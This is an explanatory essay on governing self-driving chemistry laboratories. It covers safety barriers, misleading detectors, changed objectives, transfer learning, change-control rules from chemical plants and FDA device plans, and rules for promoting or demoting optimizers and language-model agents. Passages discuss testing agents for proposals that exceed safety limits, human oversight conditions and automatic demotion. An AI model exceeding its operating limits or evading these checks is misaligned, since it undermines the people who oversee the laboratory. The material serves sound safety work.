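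The vial laboratory's barrier function keeps vials below 80 °C by limiting the warming of a vial at temperature T to 0.1 × (80 − T) °C per minute. The equipment can cool a vial by up to 1 °C per minute, and the old reaction warms it by 0.3 °C per minute, so the controller can always enforce the limit.

The new substrate, or starting material, warms the vial by 1.4 °C per minute. Even with full cooling, the vial still warms by 0.4, which the barrier allows only while

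0.1 × (80 − T) ≥ 0.4, or T ≤ 76 °C

Above 76 °C, no command satisfies the barrier. The vial passes 80 °C ten minutes later, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms.

The heater, thermometer and controller all work exactly as they did in testing. Repeating the earlier test with a vial of water would give a misleading pass, because water releases no heat. The laboratory needs calorimetry on the new substrate before the optimizer runs reactions with it unattended. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions about heat release for novel reactions until experiments support a better model. If the reaction rate is proportional to concentration, halving the concentration would reduce the warming to 0.7 °C per minute, which the equipment can handle.

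### A detector that counts a by-product as product

Now suppose the chemistry stays the same, but the laboratory buys a faster detector that cannot separate the product from one by-product.

| Condition | Product | By-product | Old detector reads | New detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 2% | 80% | 82% |
| Q | 55% | 35% | 55% | 90% |

The optimizer now ranks Q higher. Running ten stored samples through both detectors would reveal the fault, as long as some contain plenty of by-product. A routine calibration with pure product would miss it, because the new detector reads pure product correctly.

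Continuing to use the old yields would also distort the optimizer's surrogate model. The model would treat the difference between the detectors as a difference in the chemistry, and might attribute it to an improvement in Q over the winter.

An agent's ability to catch a misleading result can depend on one instrument, as the Toronto campaign shows. Liu and colleagues report that in the weakest reactions, a carbon-rich impurity reached the detector at the same time as the product. The agent detected the problem because the isotope ratios, the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms, did not fit the product, and it reported those results as upper bounds. The ratios came from a mass spectrometer, and a cheaper instrument that measured only light absorption would not have provided them.

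### An objective changed from yield to cost

In the last case, the company asks for the cheapest process instead of the highest yield, and someone changes one line in the settings file. The robot, heater, detector, safety limits and optimizer all stay the same, so an engineer inspecting the laboratory would find nothing new.

Each vial still costs £6 plus £2 for every percentage point of catalyst. The new objective is the cost of a vial divided by its yield. This gives the cost per unit of product, where one unit is the amount a vial would make at 100 per cent yield.

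| | Condition X | Condition Y |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 88% | 75% |
| Catalyst | 5% | 1% |
| Cost of the vial | £16 | £8 |
| Cost per unit of product | £18.18 | £10.67 |
| Impurity | 3% | 12% |
| Cost per unit, with purification at £1 per point of impurity | £21.59 | £26.67 |

The optimizer switches from X to Y, but if purification costs £1 per vial for each point of impurity, Y is the more expensive process.

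Any outside checks that confirmed the value of high-yield results do not show whether the new formula accounts for every important drawback. The earlier evidence about the objective therefore no longer applies, even though no machine has changed.

The laboratory can renew some of the other evidence in an afternoon. The archive already contains the yield and catalyst loading of every vial, so the laboratory can calculate the cost of each old result and replay the optimizer against those costs. It can include the cost of purification only if someone recorded the impurities.

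### Updating the selector

A bounded optimizer is easy to check after an update. The laboratory gives the old and new versions the same archived data and random seed, then compares their proposals. If the proposals match at every step of several old campaigns, the existing evidence about the optimizer's efficiency probably still applies. Otherwise, the laboratory has to repeat the replay tests on the new version.

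A language-model agent may give different answers even without an update, so the laboratory has to compare rates between versions. Suppose the old version tries to exceed a limit in 1 per cent of its proposals. The laboratory needs about 280 proposals from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It can collect these in simulation.

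Changes to the agent's prompts or tools need the same test, since either can change its behaviour. If an outside company hosts the model, the laboratory should request a fixed version and record which version it used for each choice. Otherwise the selector could change without anyone in the laboratory altering it.

### Old data in a new search

A laboratory that changes reactions can use its old results as starting assumptions for the new search, an approach called transfer learning. *The Catechol Benchmark* (2025), a set of reaction data for testing predictive models, added 283 experiments on another reaction to its own 1,227 observations and reports that learning from both was useful. But the second dataset recorded only one product, so the combined model could predict only total yield.

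Old data can also make a search worse, an effect called negative transfer. Wakabayashi and Otsuka regard this as the central risk, because old results may reflect a different calibration, ingredient source, equipment history or definition of the objective. They recommend comparing the search with one that doesn't use the old data. In August 2026, they wrote that convincing experimental demonstrations of this kind of transfer in materials optimization were still lacking.

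In October, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported a substantial test in *ActMOF*. They worked with metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules called linkers join metal units. They had 95 measured syntheses of one aluminium framework and wanted to make six related ones with the same kind of metal unit but different linkers. One Gaussian process learned the trends in the old data, and a second corrected them as results from the new framework arrived. They ran 12 experiments for each new framework, using the old data to help choose even the first three.

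All 18 starting experiments produced crystals, as did 67 of the 72 experiments overall. The score was the height of an X-ray peak divided by its width, since good crystals give tall, narrow peaks. On average, the best score in each campaign was 2.2 times the best of its first three experiments. The score for one framework rose 5.4-fold, while the score for another never exceeded its starting value.

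The old data were a good guide to the ingredients but a poorer guide to temperature. All six of the best recipes used little metal, little base and long heating, like the recipe for the original framework. But two worked best at 140 °C and four at 100 to 110 °C, compared with 120 °C for the original. Reusing 120 °C would probably have missed the best temperature for all six.

In two campaigns, the first correction turned the old trends upside down. The software then proposed a batch at 60 to 65 °C, which yielded little or no product, and recovered in the next round. A simplified example with invented yields shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the old model predicts yields of 80, 82 and 84 per cent for three vials, and the new substrate gives 71, 70 and 68. The differences may be only noise, but the best straight line through these points is

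new yield = 69.7 − 0.75 × (old prediction − 82)

For conditions where the old model predicted only 50 per cent, this line predicts about 94 per cent, so the optimizer will test them next. Starting with good conditions makes this mistake more likely, because three similar results are weak evidence of the overall trend.

These campaigns are good evidence that old data can lead to productive conditions quickly, but weaker evidence of how much the data helped. The reported gains are measured against each campaign's starting experiments, which the old data had already helped to choose. Matched campaigns without the old data would measure its effect directly.

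A laboratory that expects to change substrates can also prepare by including several in its search. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) tested optimizers on existing datasets that covered multiple substrates, and searches that included several produced conditions that transferred better to others. The vial laboratory could accept a slightly lower yield on its present substrate in return for conditions that are more likely to work on the next one.

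### Measuring distance from known chemistry

Rules about "similar" reactions need some measure of similarity. Sheng and colleagues used the Chebyshev distance to define neighbourhoods around their measured syntheses. This is the largest difference in any one variable, after putting the variables on comparable scales:

d(x, x′) = max over i of |x_i − x′_i| / r_i

In the vial laboratory, r_i could be the width of each variable's permitted range. The temperature range is 80 °C wide, so a proposal at 110 °C that otherwise matches a tested vial at 70 °C is at a Chebyshev distance of 40/80, or 0.5, from it. Averaging over all three variables would give only 0.17 because the other two settings match. The Chebyshev distance is the better warning here because it keeps the full size of the temperature difference. The laboratory could require approval for any proposal more than 0.2 from every tested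 vial.

This distance compares only recipes. If the chemist changes the substrate but keeps the same temperature, loading and time, the distance is zero, even if the reaction releases several times as much heat. Software can compare molecules by counting the structural features they share, but two molecules that share nearly all of them can still differ in the one that makes a compound explosive. The frameworks show how hard it is to choose the right features. Their best temperatures followed the type of linker, while two frameworks whose metal units formed the same kind of chain fell into different temperature groups.

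The optimizer's uncertainty is another measure of distance, though it depends on the kernel and can be too small if the kernel is too smooth. For safety, measuring the hazard itself is more useful. Two substrates are close enough to share the same heater limits if calorimetry shows that both release heat slowly enough for the equipment to remove it, even if their structures are very different.

### Widening safety limits by learning

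*Safe-SDL* proposes that a laboratory could eventually learn to widen its own operating limits. As results accumulated, it would reduce safety margins where the chemistry was well understood and keep them large elsewhere. It could also transfer safety knowledge from one class of reactions to a related class. A separate check would confirm that the wider limits had not increased the actual risk.

This is a research proposal and has not been tested. *Safe-SDL* does not settle when such transfer is valid or what margins a laboratory would need during it. Its roadmap places adaptive limits and transfer between domains in years two to four.

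In the framework study, a search for better crystals lost a batch when the old trends were reversed. A pressure model with the same error might classify the most dangerous conditions as the safest. Until researchers establish when old data can be transferred, a laboratory should use them to choose which experiments to try, but rely on new measurements to determine which are safe to run unattended.

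### Change control in chemical plants

Other industries have had to decide when a change requires a new review. US chemical plants follow 29 CFR 1910.119, a federal rule on preventing catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals. Its text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any such change, the employer must address five things:

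- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The employer must also tell the affected workers about the change and train them before the process restarts. A "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, is exempt.

Under guidance from OSHA, which enforces the rule, changes can include experimentation, a different catalyst, revised computer programs and new operating conditions to improve yield. Operators may adjust a process within its established limits, but going outside them requires a review. Temporary changes count too, because they have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody sets a time limit.

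For the vial laboratory, the declared search space would be the established limits. The optimizer could choose any vial within it, but a higher temperature ceiling, a new substrate or a larger budget would need a signed review. In Toronto, such a procedure would have provided a proper way to approve the higher injection limit.

The analogy fails in several ways. The rule applies only above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of many flammable liquids, so a laboratory with small vials would normally fall outside it. It also assumes that a plant changes only occasionally, whereas a research laboratory might change substrates every week and find a full review each time impractical. Most importantly, the rule concerns accidental releases. Changing the objective from yield to cost might not count as a change, because the chemicals, equipment and procedures stay the same. The faulty detector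 could also qualify as a replacement in kind, unless the specification required it to separate the by-product from the product.

### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

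The FDA Group, a consultancy, adds that the testing section should set acceptance criteria in advance and explain how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. It says a plan should not include changes such as new patient populations or fixes for safety problems. A changed device must also keep its intended use, according to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which describes draft guidance for devices in general.

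The vial laboratory could write such a plan for updates to its optimizer. A new version might go into service if it proposed nothing outside the limits in 1,000 replayed choices and needed at most 5 per cent more vials than the approved version to reach the target. If it failed either test, the laboratory would keep the approved version.

The underlying law, as published on Counsel Stack, also lets the FDA approve a plan if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. By the same principle, a laboratory shouldn't give a selector authority on the expectation that the next update will fix its faults. A second provision, published on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, says that when devices are compared, only the version approved before the planned changes can serve as the reference. If a laboratory instead compared each update with the previous one, the selector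 could drift far from the approved version. For example, if five updates in a row each needed 5 per cent more vials than the one before, the last would need 28 per cent more than the approved version (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

Applied to the vial laboratory, the two systems would treat the same changes quite differently.

| Change | Chemical plant rule | Predetermined plan |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate that releases more heat | Review before the first run | Probably outside the plan, like a new patient population |
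| Detector that counts a by-product | May pass as a replacement in kind | Allowed only if the plan covers it and it passes a test with by-product |
| Yield replaced by cost | May need no review | Outside the plan, because the intended use has changed |
| New optimizer version | Review, as a revised computer program | Allowed if it passes the agreed tests |

The medical model handles a change of objective better, but it depends on predicting what will change. A manufacturer usually knows what its device will be used for next year, whereas a laboratory may follow a surprising result into chemistry that nobody listed. The medical model also has an outside reviewer, the FDA, with legal power over the product, while most laboratories would write and approve their own plans, perhaps under deadline pressure.

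A laboratory could handle routine software updates under a plan and require a signed review for every other change, including any change to the objective. The review form could list the five kinds of evidence, with space to mark which ones the change affects. The selector should return to the level of authority that the remaining evidence supports until the laboratory has renewed the affected evidence.

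## Deciding to promote or demote a selector

*Safe-SDL* contains perhaps the fullest published rule for deciding when to promote or demote a selector in a self-driving laboratory. Under this rule, a system moves up to bounded autonomy after demonstrating competence, typically over hundreds of incident-free operations, rather than after a set time. It drops back automatically after a safety incident or a breach of a limit, and can advance again only after people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

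The last requirement matters because a fault can remain even after a long series of clean runs. If a fault occurs once in 200 runs on average, there is about a 22 per cent chance that it won't occur in 300 consecutive runs (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). A laboratory that responded to an accident only by restarting its count would quite often promote the same faulty system again.

*Safe-SDL* recommends sorting incident rates by severity, but its promotion rule doesn't use those categories. "Hundreds" of clean operations could therefore justify unattended work whether the worst possible outcome is a cracked vial or a fire. A vial that briefly reaches 80.1 °C also triggers the same demotion as one that bursts.

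The rule also leaves out the objective and the setting. An optimizer can have a perfect safety record while moving toward a high-yield but impure product. The rule also doesn't specify what happens to the count when the laboratory changes its chemistry, so 600 clean runs in one solvent might still count in another. No one has shown that the rule works, since Zhang and colleagues still list systematic hardware and safety validation as unfinished in a later paper from the same group.

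### Rules from large facilities and software

Le Houx proposes different criteria for synchrotrons and neutron sources, where visitors may bring their own agents. Before an agent can send commands to the instrument, it must gather information efficiently on a simulated beamline without causing a motor collision or losing the beam. An agent that manages a whole campaign also needs a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that the agent is safe to use at the facility. This approach suits visitors who have no time for hundreds of trial runs, but it relies heavily on the simulation.

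Le Houx also proposes a way to decide who is liable for damage. If the simulator gave probability P to what happened, the surprise is −ln P. If the surprise is above an agreed limit, the facility is liable because its simulator was misleading. Otherwise, the visitors are liable because their agent ignored a foreseeable outcome. With a limit of 5, a collision given a 20 per cent probability scores 1.6, so the visitors pay. A collision given a 1 in 10,000 probability scores 9.2, so the facility pays. Elsewhere, though, he says the facility is liable whenever its interlocks fail to stop an unsafe command. Under that rule, the facility would also pay for the first collision.

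Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would confirm that an agent operates at or below a stated level of autonomy, but it would not be evidence that the agent does the work well.

The most exact promotion rule comes from office software. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, measure ρ, the share of an agent's outputs in a given period that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if all of the following hold:

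- ρ is lower than it was three periods earlier
- ρ is no higher than a fixed threshold
- enough outputs pass a quality score, if a validated one exists
- a person has recorded their authorization

Suppose the vial laboratory uses periods of 50 vials and a threshold of 5 per cent. If the chemist corrected eight proposals three periods ago and two in the latest period, ρ has fallen from 16 to 4 per cent, and the optimizer passes the first two conditions. But an optimizer that never needed a correction would always fail the first condition, because its ρ would already be zero and could not fall. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, did not test the promotion rule. Their small trial measured the quality of written answers.

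*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time. If a software agent has safely restarted a service hundreds of times, that is no evidence that it can safely replace passwords. Similarly, choosing 600 good vials is no evidence that a selector should set its own temperature ceiling.

### Combining the evidence

Combining a laboratory's evidence into a single score with a weighted average can hide a serious weakness behind strengths. Suppose the vial laboratory scores its optimizer out of 100 on five kinds of evidence.

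| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| The machines do what they are told | 95 |
| The model of what is dangerous is sound | 90 |
| The objective is worth maximising | 20 |
| The optimizer is efficient | 98 |
| The incident record is clean | 97 |
| Average | 80 |

With a pass mark of 75, the optimizer is promoted even though the laboratory has little reason to think it is maximising the right thing. If the laboratory required at least 75 on every line, the optimizer would stay at its current level until someone had checked the objective.

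Requiring a selector to meet every condition can hold back a sound one, because tests are imperfect. If a sound selector has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. Repeating failed tests gives sound selectors another chance, but it also helps bad ones. A selector with a 10 per cent chance of passing a test has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The laboratory should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, or replace a doubtful result with that of a larger test.

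Some safeguards can reasonably make up for weak evidence about the same hazard. For example, if a blast shield reliably contains a burst vial, the laboratory needs less evidence that the optimizer will never cause one. Efficiency cannot make up for an impure product, however, because efficiency and purity are separate concerns. An overall score is still useful for choosing between selectors that have already met every condition.

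### Forty vials overnight

Suppose the vial laboratory has completed 600 clean runs. The optimizer chose the conditions without anyone approving each choice, but a chemist was always in the building. The staff now want to run 40 vials overnight with nobody there, which would take eight hours at five vials an hour.

After 600 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent per run. The chance of at least one incident during the night could then be as high as

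1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. Whether this is acceptable depends on the incident. At the bound, the laboratory should expect 0.2 incidents a night. If the incident is a cracked vial that costs £50 to replace and clean up, the expected loss is at most £10, which is a small price for 40 results.

Now suppose the vials contain a flammable solvent, and a leak could start a fire that costs £200,000. Under the same bound, the expected loss could be as high as £40,000 a night. The true figure is probably far lower, because a fire needs a source of ignition as well as a leak. But we can't tell how much lower from the 600 clean runs, which all took place with someone nearby who could have put a fire out.

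Waiting for more clean runs is a poor solution. The laboratory would need about 120,000 of them to bring the upper bound on the probability of a fire in a single night below one in 1,000. At 50 runs a day, that would take more than six years.

It would be better to remove the solvent. *Safe-SDL* calls this inherent safety, which means designing a process so that it can do less harm. Its examples include limiting the energy available for release and using an inert gas to prevent oxidation. If the reaction works in water, the vials need no flammable solvent. If it doesn't, the laboratory could use less solvent or fill the enclosure with nitrogen, though nitrogen can suffocate anyone who enters. Switching to a non-flammable but toxic solvent might only replace one serious hazard with another.

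Changing to water also changes the chemistry, so the old record no longer fully applies. The chemist measures the heat and pressure again, checks the yield and purity, and runs 50 vials by day. If none cracks, the upper bound on cracked vials is about 6 per cent per run, much higher than before. At that rate, 40 vials could produce 2.4 cracks on average, at a cost of £120. Despite its weaker record, the laboratory has a much better case for running overnight, provided it has also dealt with any other serious hazards, such as toxic gas.

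### Who decides, and what they record

The people who built the selector should supply evidence, but they should not decide alone whether to promote or demote it. They want it to succeed, and they may not notice what they left out of its design. For example, if they forgot about impurity when they wrote the objective, they could easily forget it again when they review the objective.

*Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers for the operating limits, and equipment suppliers for reliable hardware. A promotion depends on all of these, so the vial laboratory should require signatures from at least two people: a chemist who can judge the objective and a safety officer outside the group that built the optimizer. A small laboratory without a safety officer could ask a colleague from another group to sign instead.

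A person's signature provides little oversight if they can't refuse to sign. Jarmak cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must be able to stop the action, see the relevant evidence, decide without being pushed towards a default, and intend to do the job. She also suggests asking reviewers to predict the effects of what they are approving before they see the answer, to test whether they understand it. The safety officer might have to explain which hazards the heater's limit does not cover and how to stop the robot overnight.

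The decision should end in a written record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage computer networks, describes each level of autonomy as a contract that lists the permitted tools, required evidence, approval gates, audit duties and budget. A similar record for the vial laboratory might look like this:

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Permission | The approved version of the optimizer may choose up to 40 vials a night without individual approval |
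| Limits | This reaction in water only, within the tested ranges, at a cost of no more than £640 a night |
| Evidence | Heat and pressure measurements, 50 clean runs in water, tests of the heater's limits, replay results and independent purity checks |
| Excluded | Changing the solvent, the ranges, the method, the budget or the objective |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if the chemistry, equipment, software or objective changes |
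| Demotion | Immediately after a fire, an injury or a failed safety limit, or after three cracked vials in any block of 200 runs |
| Signatures | The chemist and the outside safety officer |

Temporary changes in chemical plants tend to become permanent by default. The expiry date keeps the permission from doing the same, because the laboratory has to decide whether to renew it.

### Taking authority away

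Demotion should be easier than promotion because waiting for a meeting could leave a dangerous system running. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a person must authorize promotion, but demotion is automatic when the correction rate passes a threshold. They use a rate so that ordinary errors don't constantly move the agent up and down.

A laboratory needs both kinds of trigger, because one fire is enough to stop overnight work but one cracked vial usually isn't. If the true rate of cracks were 0.5 per cent, demoting the optimizer after every crack would interrupt about 18 per cent of nights. Under the three-crack rule, the same rate would trigger a demotion in only about 8 per cent of 200-run blocks. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the rule would almost always trigger a demotion within 200 runs.

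The demotion can also be narrow. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks and lose authority only for the type of incident they are handling badly. If all the cracked vials were above 100 °C, the vial laboratory could require approval for hot vials and let the others continue. This is reasonable only if the fault is confined to hot vials, which a few cracks may not establish.

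Poor test results, as well as accidents, should trigger demotion. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, withdraws authority automatically if performance on a repeated test falls too far, for example after a model upgrade. The vial laboratory could rerun its replay tests every month and demote the optimizer before a bad update spoils any samples.

Automatic demotion must also leave the laboratory in a safe state. Le Houx would return control to a person when an agent leaves its operating limits, which works if someone is at the instrument. When no one is there, the vial laboratory should turn off the heat, keep the cooling on and call the chemist. It should also test this response. Jarmak describes a check in one of her own systems that was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but silently stopped blocking them when a program it depended on was missing.

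An overnight run in July 2026 shows why finding the cause matters. Möller and colleagues were using their agent to optimize a reaction on a flow-chemistry platform. The agent recommended taking at most eight new measurements and stopping for equipment errors or repeated failures, and the operator agreed. The first measurement gave a record yield of 58.81 per cent. The second returned an error and no yield, so the program paused the campaign. The agent advised checking the instrument's logs before retrying.

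The next morning, the operator told the agent to treat the error as another random measurement failure and continue. The retry gave 54.50 per cent, but three of the next four measurements gave zero, and the run after that failed before analysis. A technician later advised discarding everything from the first error onwards, including the retry that had looked successful. The laboratory lost six runs after the restart, each taking roughly 40 to 60 minutes. Nobody was in danger, but the operator and agent would have carried on in the same way if the first error had been an early sign of something worse.

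### Objections to strict rules

Approvals and reviews take time that an automated laboratory is supposed to save. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. An agent reasoned for about one hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast. But the agent concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made errors that only human inspection caught. The human team's catalyst was also more active on average than those from two agent runs. Some of the 34.7 hours therefore improved the results. A laboratory can save the rest by approving a whole campaign at once and removing reviews first where mistakes do little harm.

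A more serious objection is that no selector may ever meet the criteria. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which proposes similar gates for agents that analyse satellite images during disasters, found that no agent had formally passed even the first one. This was partly because no benchmark reported both how reliably an agent succeeded over repeated attempts and whether it declined to answer when it should. When a test is missing, someone needs to run it. The paper supports only assistive roles for these agents until better tests exist, and even then it would allow action without approval only for low-consequence tasks, such as screening out cloudy images.

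However, the objection is sometimes correct for rare and severe accidents. Jarmak accepts that a system may never complete enough runs to justify removing human approval, even if every run is clean, and she would keep approval permanently for some irreversible actions. The vial laboratory could remove the hazard or reduce the selector's permissions. If it can do neither, the chemist should keep approving the hazardous experiments.

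Automatic demotion also gives researchers a reason to hide a cracked vial. The three-crack rule reduces this temptation because one report has no immediate penalty, but the temptation returns after two reports, when a third would trigger demotion.

*Safe-SDL* recommends keeping reporting free of blame. To do this, the laboratory could promise that a report of a minor near miss will never cause a demotion by itself. It can't promise this for a near miss that could have killed someone, but in that case it could pause only the affected experiments, investigate within a day or two, and give the researcher who reported the problem priority on the machine afterwards.
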